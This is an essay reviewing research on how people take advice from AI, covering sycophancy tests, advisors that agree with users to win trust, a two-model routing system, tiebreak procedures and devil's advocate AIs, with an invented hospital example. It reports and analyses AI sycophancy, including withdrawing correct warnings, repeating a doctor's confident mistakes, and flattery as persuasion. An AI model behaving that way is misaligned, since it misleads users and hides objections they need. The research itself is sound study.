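All these tests use scripted or simulated users. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the model's answers as seeking their approval, which is what sycophancy means. Researchers instead gave the model an invented user profile, asked if it was sure, inserted misleading words or images, or had another language model grade the replies. One study used human raters, but they judged the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias" when researchers haven't measured people's perceptions. Bhalla and Gligorić acknowledge the same gap in their own work.

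The objection matters less for an advisor than for a companion. If an AI withdraws a correct warning because the doctor sounded confident, the patient is in danger whether or not the doctor noticed the AI giving in. Users' perception could even be a misleading standard, since people mistake the most effective flattery for honest agreement. But scripted tests can't show that real users write similar messages, or that the resulting changes in the advice affect their decisions.

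A hospital could answer the objection with an experiment on cases whose right answers it will eventually know. Doctors would record their unaided decisions and explain them in their own words. The AI would answer each case twice, once with the doctor's explanation and once without it, and the hospital would randomly choose which answer the doctor saw. After making a final decision, each doctor would rate whether the AI had given in to her, opposed her for the sake of it, or judged the case on its merits.

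The hospital could then compare the doctor's ratings with the automated scores and with the number of useful objections that disappeared. If the ratings followed the scores, the automated tests would be measuring something people recognise as flattery or contrarianism. If useful objections disappeared and doctors didn't notice, the hospital would have a stronger reason to keep the automated tests, because it could not rely on its doctors to report the problem. Personal advice would need a different experiment, because people may reasonably want some validation and often no later outcome shows who was right.

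## Getting a correct objection taken seriously

An advisor can pass all these tests and still be no help, because the doctor may ignore its objections. The risk is greatest for an AI chosen to be right where she is wrong. It has to contradict her often, and Pescetelli and Yeung found in their experiments with dots that people who can't check an advisor's accuracy tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them. By the time the AI objects to a serious mistake, she may have stopped listening. An AI that shares her habits keeps her trust more easily but catches fewer of her mistakes.

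### Similar and dissimilar machines

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, measured both sides of this conflict in experiments with 901 people. The three tasks were judging from a photograph whether someone is over 21, predicting whether a defendant will commit a new crime within two years, and predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. To find out which cases people usually get wrong, the researchers first had 305 people answer 50 cases each.

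The researchers then made artificial advisors by reversing some of the correct answers. The "human-like" advisor was wrong only on the cases people found hardest, another was wrong only on the cases they found easiest, and a third was wrong at random. All three had the same accuracy, which in one version equaled that of the first group's majority vote (60% to 76%, depending on the task) and in another was 84%.

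The other 596 people answered each case, saw the advice and answered again. For the first 25 cases, they learned afterwards whether they and the advisor had been right.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor disagreed with the first answer | 26% of cases | 44% | 57% |
| Person switched when the advisor disagreed | 43% of disagreements | 31% | 26% |
| Person switched to the advisor's answer | 11% of all cases | 14% | 15% |

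People accepted the human-like advisor's objections more readily, but the opposite advisor made more than twice as many, so it changed more decisions overall. People also rated the human-like advisor as more useful and more predictable, and thought it was about 6 percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate.

People's final answers were slightly more accurate with the opposite advisor, partly because they also accepted more bad advice from the human-like one. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant. The researchers estimate that people accepted 47% of the human-like advisor's correct objections and 34% of its wrong ones, compared with 36% and 12% for the opposite advisor. Acceptance was therefore about 11 points lower for the opposite advisor's correct objections and about 22 points lower for its wrong ones.

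Grgić-Hlača and colleagues find no evidence that similarity helps people tell good advice from bad. Their estimates suggest that dissimilarity might help, probably because the opposite advisor made its mistakes on easy cases, where people could spot them. A real AI's errors would rarely be confined to easy cases, and a doctor might find them harder to recognise.

### Which agreements build trust

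Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The first 20 cases were ones that people tend to feel confident about. Each participant saw a version of the model that matched most people's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Every version was right 70% of the time, but nobody told the participants this.

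All the versions then gave the same advice on ten harder cases. People who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, whether the model was right or wrong. So agreeing with people when they were confident made them more likely to follow the model when they were uncertain, but it didn't improve how well they used the advice.

In a second experiment, 466 participants also learned, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Its accuracy then affected how much they relied on it, while its earlier agreement with them had no clear effect. This is encouraging because it suggests that knowing an advisor's accuracy can replace agreement as a reason for trust. But participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment also learned their advisor's accuracy halfway through, and they still preferred the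 human-like advisor. They had seen which cases their advisor got wrong, and a few absurd mistakes may influence people more than a good average.

Agreement on uncertain cases seems to matter less. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, varied how often a model agreed with 493 participants on hard predictions about whether defendants would be rearrested. This had little effect on how much participants later relied on the model, but when they received no feedback, more agreement made them more confident in their own predictions.

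### A model of trust and reliance

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model. It makes three assumptions about the person receiving advice:

1. When her confidence is above some threshold, she keeps her own answer whatever the AI recommends.
2. When her confidence is below the threshold, she adopts the AI's answer with probability *r*, and otherwise keeps her own.
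3. Her reliance *r* equals 1 minus the share of confident cases in which the AI contradicts her.

In the confident cases, the error rate is simply hers. In the unsure cases, it is a mixture of the AI's error rate and her own:

error in unsure cases = AI's error + (her error − AI's error) × disagreement in confident cases

Adding her errors in the confident cases gives what they call the team loss. Suppose the AI contradicts her in 30% of confident cases, so her reliance is 0.7. In unsure cases, she is wrong 40% of the time and the AI 10%, so the error rate in those cases is 10% + (40% − 10%) × 0.3 = 19%. If she relied on the AI fully, it would be 10%.

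Improving the AI on the unsure cases helps less than it should. If its error rate there fell from 10% to 5%, the team's would fall only from 19% to 15.5%, because she ignores the AI 30% of the time. Her distrust would also do more harm. Every 10 points of disagreement in the confident cases would add 3.5 points of error in the unsure ones, up from 3.

A developer would therefore like the AI to agree with her where she is confident and to be accurate where she is not. Amin, Yin and Khanna argue that one model can't do both well. In their example, a college admissions committee is confident when it judges applicants from privileged backgrounds. For those applicants, the test score should count for three quarters of the decision and school grades for one quarter. For the other applicants, the weights should be reversed. A model that applies the same weights to everyone has to compromise between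 the two.

They prove a lower limit on the cost of this compromise. It gives the extra loss in unsure cases for each unit of disagreement removed from the confident ones:

cost ≥ (λ/κ) × (d_c/d_a) × (−cos φ)

Here d_a is the distance from the model's current settings to the best settings for agreeing with the human, and d_c is the distance to the best settings for the unsure cases. The angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest is φ, so −cos φ is positive when reducing one loss increases the other. The factor λ depends on how steeply the losses curve. The factor κ is 2α − 1, where α is the human's accuracy in confident cases, so the cost is higher when her confident judgments are less accurate. As the model approaches perfect imitation, d_a approaches zero and the cost of further agreement grows without limit, provided the two aims still conflict.

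The proof covers fairly simple models, and the conflict arises because a single one can't apply both sets of weights. A more flexible model could, if it could recognise which group an applicant belonged to. The theorem also assumes that when the human is confident, the AI's answer affects only trust, so copying the human does no direct harm. This leaves out the more troubling conflict, in which the AI has a correct objection to a confident judgment and has to choose between raising it and keeping the human's trust.

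### Two models instead of one

Amin, Yin and Khanna propose training two models. The "aligned" model learns to predict the human's own decisions, mainly from cases where she is confident. The "complementary" model learns the correct answers, mainly from cases where she is unsure. For each new case, the system shows her the answer of whichever model is more confident:

- if the aligned model's confidence is at least as high as the complementary model's, show the aligned model's answer
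- otherwise, show the complementary model's answer

This rule doesn't require measuring the human's confidence. It relies on the aligned model being more confident than the complementary one wherever she is confident. If that holds, and if the aligned model is nearly as accurate as the complementary one in the cases where she is unsure and the rule picks the aligned model, the rule performs almost as well as one that used her measured confidence.

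The system was tested on 4,054 photographs of dogs and everyday objects. People usually recognise a parachute with confidence but have trouble telling some dog breeds apart.

| Advisor | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
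| Two models with the routing rule | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The human alone was right 65.1% of the time. The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the model trained for team performance, or about 6 and 4 percentage points.

This test simulated the human, so no person took advice from the system. The researchers simulated her answers and confidence using data from an earlier study in which people labelled 500 of the images, and her response to the advice using the three assumptions above. The results therefore show how well the system would work if people behaved as simulated, but not whether they do.

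Some of the team's gain in this comparison probably came from better answers rather than greater trust. The two-model system was right 82.6% of the time on its own, almost 13 points more often than the standard AI, partly because the researchers stopped training each model early to leave room for the human to contribute. The system alone was 7.5 points more accurate than the human using it, so the pair did not achieve complementarity.

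### Agreeing with confident mistakes

When the human is confident, this system mostly repeats her view, even if she is wrong, and gains her trust by agreeing. Amin, Yin and Khanna justify this with their first assumption, which is that a confident person would have ignored the objection anyway. Withholding it would then do no harm.

Confident people are harder to persuade, but they probably don't stop listening altogether. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, the odds that they would adopt it were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence. If people adopted the AI's answer 80% of the time at the lowest confidence, for example, they would still adopt it about 31% of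 the time at the highest. The statistical method assumes a gradual decline, however, so it can't rule out a sharper one. The participants also had good reason to listen, since they solved only 37% of the puzzles alone and knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so an experienced doctor would probably give way less often.

In an invented example, a hospital doctor makes 2,000 decisions and is confident about half of them. She gets 100 of the confident ones wrong. An honest AI objects to 100 of her confident decisions and is right 70 times. She accepts 40% of its correct objections (28) and 20% of its wrong ones (6), or 34 in total. When she is unsure, she is wrong 40% of the time and the AI 10%, as before, and her reliance on the AI follows the formula.

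| What the AI does in confident cases | Errors in confident cases | Errors in unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her view | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Makes 70 correct and 30 wrong objections | 78 | 130 | 208 |
| Makes only the 70 correct objections | 72 | 121 | 193 |

An AI that repeats her view does slightly better than the honest AI if all errors are equally bad. The honest AI does better if an error made when she is confident does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as one made when she is unsure. That could easily be true in medicine. A doctor who is unsure about a shadow on an X-ray will probably order a scan or ask a colleague, so somebody may catch her mistake. If she is sure it is pneumonia, the AI may be the only check left.

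Making fewer wrong objections is a better way to gain trust, as the last row shows. The AI then contradicts her less often without hiding anything. Lu and Yin similarly recommend that a model agree with people where they are confident "and actually correct", which an accurate AI does without imitating anyone. They also warn that using knowledge of human behaviour to nudge people into relying blindly on AI would be unethical and even dangerous.

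The table also leaves out how the AI's agreement affects her confidence. If the AI seems to confirm a wrong diagnosis, she may cancel a follow-up X-ray.

The routing rule could also make her habitual mistakes the hardest to correct. If she always prescribes too low a dose, the aligned model can predict that dose with near certainty. The rule will then tend to show her the low dose, even when the complementary model has found the right one.

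An AI could avoid the false confirmation by giving no advice in confident cases. Only contradiction reduces trust in the reliance formula, so the AI would keep as much trust as if it had repeated her view. But it would still withhold its correct objections.

### What happens when users find out

If a doctor learned that the AI usually repeats her view when she is confident, she would have no reason to take its agreement as support. She might also wonder whether she had trusted it for the wrong reason when she was unsure. She had seen it get many answers right, but most were her own, so she couldn't use them to judge its skill on the cases where she needed help.

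No experiment has yet tested how users react to learning that an AI agreed with them to keep their trust. The closest evidence comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), in which people took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive. After the researchers revealed the incentive, participants trusted AI in general less than before the study, even if they had used an interface designed to expose the manipulation as it happened. A doctor might react less strongly to an AI that agreed with her to keep her trust, because it wasn't working for someone else's benefit. But her distrust could still spread to the hospital's other AI systems.

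The hospital could tell its doctors about the design from the start. A doctor who knew that the AI gave independent advice only in unsure cases, and how accurate that advice was, could still rely on it in those cases. But her trust would then come from the accuracy figure, so having the AI repeat her view in the other cases would serve little purpose.

### Giving her a record of past objections

The AI's track record gives the doctor a reason to trust its objection, without any change to the advice itself. It works best if she can see the outcome of each case. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. The AI argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants,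 and for the wrong answer in all five with others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the AI that was always wrong. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. So when people can't see an advisor's record, its influence may depend more on how it talks to them than on how accurate it is.

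Feedback helped people recognize the bad advisor more than it helped them trust the good one. They relied heavily on the AI at first, lost trust when they saw it make mistakes, and gained little when it was right. An older study, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), found that outcome feedback did raise trust but improved performance less. People who received it made more very accurate estimates but also more large errors.

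An overall accuracy figure is also too broad. An AI can be right 90% of the time mainly because most cases are easy, and the doctor needs to know how often it is right when it contradicts her. In the invented example, the hospital could tell her that when she was confident and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 70 times out of 100. That would give her a good reason to look again, while a figure of 20 would justify her scepticism. To produce this figure, the hospital would have to ask doctors to record how sure they were along with their unaided decisions.

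### Explaining the objection

The AI can also show her what it has noticed. People in the jar experiment gave more weight to an advisor with a better view, and a doctor may do the same if the AI points to a scan she hasn't seen. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies this idea with a system that adds supporting information when a user's trust is low, without changing its recommendation.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether the person can check it. Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support in two further experiments, in which the AI was right on 60% of the problems. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its written reasoning. The explanations helped them accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. On visual puzzles, explanations did not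 help significantly more than the answer alone. In the 27-person experiment, they made people more confident but not more accurate.

Readers can find a faulty step in a written argument about a logic question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern against the picture. A doctor can easily verify that "the patient had a normal scan on 3 March", for example, but "the texture of the shadow suggests a tumour" may persuade her without giving her much to check.

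### Showing how sure the AI is

A stated confidence level can help people tell a strong objection from a weak one. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing people the AI's confidence increased their trust when that confidence was above 80%, but made little difference when it was between 50% and 80%. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people relied more on an AI that displayed its confidence, and that their reliance better matched whether it was right.

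This doesn't work for every task. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, showing the AI's probability for each possible answer did not significantly improve accuracy on the visual puzzles, and on the logic questions people did no better than with the answer alone (47.0% against 48.5%). The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the AI reports 95% confidence in objections that are right only 70% of the time, the doctor will learn to ignore the number.

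*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) suggests a form of alignment that does not change the AI's answers. It proves that when an AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with people's confidence in their own predictions, it is possible to learn more efficiently how best to use both. The result is theoretical and covers only yes-or-no outcomes, but it shows that an AI can become easier to work with without agreeing more often.

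A hospital could combine all three in one message, telling the doctor that the AI disagrees and is 90% sure, that it has found a scan from another hospital, and that it has been right in 70 of its last 100 objections to confident diagnoses. The doctor may still dismiss the objection. For the most dangerous errors, the hospital could then ask another person to decide, which takes time but doesn't require the AI to hide its view.

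## Who should settle a disagreement

When a doctor and her AI disagree, she usually decides who is right, although one of the two answers is her own. People tend to keep an answer they have already given, so she may reject a correct objection even after reading it carefully. A hospital could instead have a colleague who has not yet taken a position decide.

### A second person breaks the tie

*Beyond AI advice* compares these two arrangements. It proposes a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, which has three steps:

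1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Whichever answer is adopted, at least one person chose it without the AI's influence. This matters where the law requires a human to approve each decision.

The researchers reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and whether defendants would be rearrested. Each dataset included decisions made with and without an AI's advice. To simulate the procedure, they paired people who had judged the same case unaided, treating one as the first judge and the other as the tiebreaker. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

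The tiebreak was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Task and judges | Gain over ordinary advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, members of the public | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
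| Deepfake videos, members of the public | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Bowel lesions, 10 experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Bowel lesions, 11 less experienced doctors | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |

In the main results, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, but the detailed figures are as low as 20% for the bowel experts.

A hospital should probably expect less than the pooled gain. More than half of the cases came from the rearrest dataset, where the gain was unusually large. Weighting the ten datasets equally gives an average gain of about 3.4 points, and the gains in the four medical datasets ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points.

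### Why the tiebreak does better

In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right. People who received its advice adopted its answer in only 34% of these cases. In another 13% of all cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

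The next table multiplies these rates out for 100 decisions. The totals are arithmetic on rounded estimates, not figures from the paper.

| Who settles the disagreement | Errors corrected (of 21) | Right answers lost (of 13) | Net gain over the first person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after reading the advice | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| A second person | 14.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Nobody (the AI's answer always wins) | 21 | 13 | 8 |

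Advice therefore adds about 4.5 correct decisions per 100 to what people achieve alone. (The pooled figure of 4.45 is instead the further gain from using a tiebreaker.) The tiebreaker adds about 8, no more than the hospital would gain by always following the AI.

Tiebreakers were hardly better than the first judges at telling a correct AI from a wrong one. Their rates of accepting right objections and rejecting wrong ones add up to 118%, compared with 114% for people with advice and about 100% for random choices. They differed mainly in siding with the AI much more often, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements. If these rates stayed the same, the tiebreak would be more accurate than ordinary advice whenever the AI was right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

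Tiebreakers rejected so few of the AI's mistakes because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. The first person's correct answers on such cases may have been partly luck, and a second person judging the same cases from scratch was right slightly less than half the time.

### When the tiebreak can beat the AI

If everyone judges independently, each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, the accuracy of the tiebreak is

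*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If doctors are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the final answer is right 82.6% of the time, more often than a doctor or the AI alone. A majority vote of three such doctors would be right 78.4% of the time.

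This small advantage over the AI disappears if the doctor and the AI share many errors. If both are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%, and the tiebreaker is right in 70% of disputed cases, accuracy falls to 79%. Nobody reviews cases where the doctor and the AI agree, so the tiebreaker can't correct the errors they share.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested the method on six datasets. The method beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the method on all six, so the case for the tiebreak depends largely on whether there are other reasons to keep people in charge.

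The hospital can also adjust which cases reach the second person. If the AI reports a probability, the hospital can set it to flag a tumour at 20% instead of 50%. The AI will then disagree more often with a doctor who sees no tumour, so a colleague will check more of the patients the doctor was about to send home. If the AI flags everyone, two people have to clear each patient. Berger and colleagues point out that a fixed majority vote among people doesn't allow this adjustment.

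### Choosing the tiebreaker

The tiebreaker's skill makes a large difference. *Beyond AI advice* sorted people into three groups by their unaided accuracy, using the studies where the same people worked with and without AI. The table shows how many points the tiebreak gained or lost compared with giving the first person the AI's advice.

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
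|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgment and save its senior doctors for the disputed cases. But the benefit is probably smaller than the table shows. The researchers used the same unaided answers to rank people and to simulate the tiebreaks, so some "strong" tiebreakers may just have been lucky on those cases.

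The method works poorly when nobody available is much better than chance. In the hotel-review dataset, people alone spotted fake reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. By the formula, the tiebreak is only about 70% accurate, because the second person does little better than chance. It still beat ordinary advice by 6.6 points, because people followed so little of that advice. But participants who were also told how accurate the AI was beat the tiebreak by 6.0 points. Participants also beat it, by smaller margins, when the advice came with a heatmap of the important words or with example reviews.

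Those were the tiebreak's only losses in 16 comparisons with AIs that gave explanations. It won 11 and roughly tied two. Three of the wins are weak evidence about advice, because participants in those conditions saw an explanation without the AI's answer.

A simulated tiebreaker also differs from a real one because nobody in these datasets knew that a case was in dispute. A colleague who knew might take more care, or might guess which answer came from the AI and favour the other. The hospital could prevent the guessing by mixing disputed cases with ordinary ones and showing the colleague neither answer.

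The two people in each simulated pair had also seen the same photograph, video or description. A doctor who has examined a patient may know something that the records leave out, and a colleague who overruled her from the records would do so without that information. The tiebreak is therefore better suited to reading X-rays than to decisions at the bedside. At the bedside, the doctor could write down what she observed, but not her conclusion, before the colleague decides.

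### A second opinion for the same judge

A hospital could instead show the doctor the colleague's opinion next to the AI's and let her make the final decision. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this arrangement in *Does More Advice Help?*, using three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. The second opinions came from people who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers.

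In the first experiment, 428 participants either saw a second opinion on every review or never saw one. Second opinions made them less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Participants trusted the AI less when the second person disagreed with it, whether or not it was correct, but they didn't trust it more when the two agreed.

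With second opinions that usually matched the AI's, participants followed wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often but rejected right advice about 6 points more often. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, this means a net loss of 1.6 correct decisions per 100. The gains and losses would balance at an AI accuracy of about 66%, so constant second opinions would help only with a less accurate AI, if people reacted to it in the same way.

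In the second experiment, with 516 participants, some of the second opinions were labeled as coming from another AI. The label made no significant difference. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that saw second opinions than in the group that saw none.

Letting people ask for a second opinion looked more promising. In the third experiment, with 336 participants, only about a third of those who could ask did. Lu and colleagues compared 31 of those who asked with similar people who couldn't ask. Those who asked followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, and didn't reject right advice significantly more often. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference could be chance. People who choose to ask may also differ from others in ways that matching on age or education doesn't remove.

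This benefit appeared only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that too many disagreements mislead people, but the quality of the opinions could also explain it. Judging by the published agreement rates, second opinions that usually agreed with the AI were right about 72% of the time, while those that usually disagreed were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Opinions that inaccurate would be little help however they were presented.

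### Several AIs at once

A hospital with no spare colleague to settle a disagreement might consult more AIs instead. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases each. The tasks were to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater wanted another date. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

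Three AIs helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

What the panel did to people depended on whether it was unanimous. The table shows the results for three AIs.

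| Task | Switched to the AIs' answer: unanimous | Switched: split 2–1 | Kept a right answer against wrong AIs: unanimous | Kept a right answer: split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But when they were all wrong, most people who had started with the correct answer gave it up. In panels of five, a single dissenting AI reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task was smaller and not significant. People still became more accurate after a 4–1 vote but not after a 3–2 vote, which also left them less confident on two of the tasks.

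Tsuchiya and Baba call the effect of unanimity "conformity pressure", and some participants did write that repeated opinions felt pushy, but the evidence that the pressure was social is weak. Ratings of pressure averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were linked to switching in only one of the six groups with several AIs. In a further study with 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style didn't change how much people relied on them. Most participants may simply have treated the AIs' agreement as evidence.

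If so, they probably gave it too much weight. All the AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they could easily make the same mistake. Three systems trained on one hospital's records would have the same problem. When the hospital shows the doctor a unanimous vote, it should tell her what data the systems share. It should also check how often such votes are right when they contradict her.

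### Opposing on instruction

Sometimes everyone agrees, including the AI. Groups that worry about missing something when this happens often appoint a devil's advocate, a person who argues against the favoured view whatever their own opinion.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared devil's advocacy with real disagreement. Nemeth describes that experiment and an earlier one in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the earlier one, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one member appeared to favour a much higher sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

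Although the arguments were identical, people who faced a sincere dissenter wrote down thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in support of their own position.

The 2001 experiment compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. The group knew that one advocate believed the assigned position and that another didn't, but didn't know what the third believed. Only sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the argument had no significant effect. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they have no chance of changing that person's mind.

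Both experiments measured the range of ideas people considered, not whether they reached a correct answer. The results still suggest that a doctor may dismiss an AI's argument if she knows the hospital told it to object.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, found a more favourable result when a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate. Groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with a recommendation from a separate AI. GPT-3.5 challenged either that recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

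Groups used the recommendations significantly better when the model challenged those recommendations and kept responding to what people said. Challenging the group's majority had no significant effect. The improvement came mainly on ordinary cases. The researchers had deliberately trained the recommending AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes, and it was only 48% accurate for them. The interactive challenger didn't clearly help groups catch those errors. The groups that made the best decisions also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a hospital that chose between designs by asking its staff might reject the most useful one.

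The best role for an AI may also depend on how accurate it is. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer, one that analyses the options and one that acts as devil's advocate. When the AI performed poorly, having it analyse the options could be better than having it recommend an answer.

### Labelling an assigned argument

An opposing case is most useful when it contains something the doctor can check. Suppose the doctor, a colleague and the AI all think a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia. The AI could list the findings that would point to a tumour and note that nobody has compared this X-ray with last year's. That comparison is worth making even if the AI thinks a tumour is unlikely. The display should show that the hospital asked for this argument, with the AI's own estimate beside it, such as a 5% chance of a tumour.

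Without the label, the doctor might take the argument as a sign that the AI had found something wrong. Like any contrarian advisor, the AI would object whatever she decided, so only the content of its argument can help her.

The hospital also has to keep assigned objections out of the AI's accuracy record. Suppose an AI has been right in 70 of 100 real objections to a doctor's confident diagnoses. The hospital then has it argue against another 100 random confident diagnoses, and the doctor is right about 90 of them. Counting both kinds together would give the AI 80 correct objections out of 200, or 40%. The doctor would then trust its real objections less because it had followed instructions to argue. The hospital could instead judge assigned arguments by randomly including them in some cases and comparing the final decisions with those made without them.

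A similar problem arises if an AI presents somebody else's view as its own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system that does this with a group member's minority opinion, to protect that person from social pressure. This could help a junior doctor who is afraid to contradict a consultant. But if the junior doctor also speaks up, the group will hear one opinion twice and may think two advisors reached it independently. The system could protect the junior doctor equally well by saying the view came from an unnamed member of the team.

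### Choosing an arrangement

Whether a tiebreaker is worth using depends on how much harm an error would do. Among the 109 dermatologists, the tiebreak added 3.3 correct decisions per 100 and required about 33 second judgments, or ten for each extra correct decision. The less experienced doctors judging bowel lesions needed about 22 for each extra correct decision. Ten extra readings are probably justified to catch a melanoma, but not to choose between two similar skin creams. For minor decisions that are easy to reverse, the doctor can read the AI's advice and decide for herself.

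When errors are serious, the hospital should first find out who is good at the task. If a skilled colleague is available, that person should judge the disputed cases without seeing either answer. If the hospital's doctors are barely better than chance and the AI is much more accurate, a second doctor will add little. The hospital would do better to follow the AI where the law allows, and otherwise to show the doctor how accurate the AI is and let her decide. If the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with the doctor, she should make the final decision, because a tiebreaker would accept too many of the AI's mistakes.

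In an emergency, the doctor may have no colleague to ask and have to settle the disagreement herself. If she can't tell who is right, she can choose the option that is easier to undo, such as ordering the scan before sending the patient home. Assigning an opposing case makes more sense before a major operation that everyone supports, when there is time to check the objections and no disagreement that would prompt the doctor to consult a second person.

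## Judging advice when there is no agreed right answer

A hospital can eventually find out whether a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, but people also ask AI about decisions that nobody can check this way. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over who should look after their mother, and walks out. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong, and it says she was and should apologise. Nobody can mark that answer right or wrong, because reasonable people who knew all the facts could still disagree about it.

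Parts of her question have right answers. She may have misremembered what she promised, or misjudged what a carer would cost, and evaluators can test an advisor on these points as on any factual question. But she still has to decide how much she owes her sister. Evaluators can't use net gain or marginal value to score advice about that, because both measures require a right answer.

### How often models take the user's side

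One substitute is to compare the AI's judgments with other people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, using three collections:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often
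- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong, all of which readers had answered with yes, while the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases
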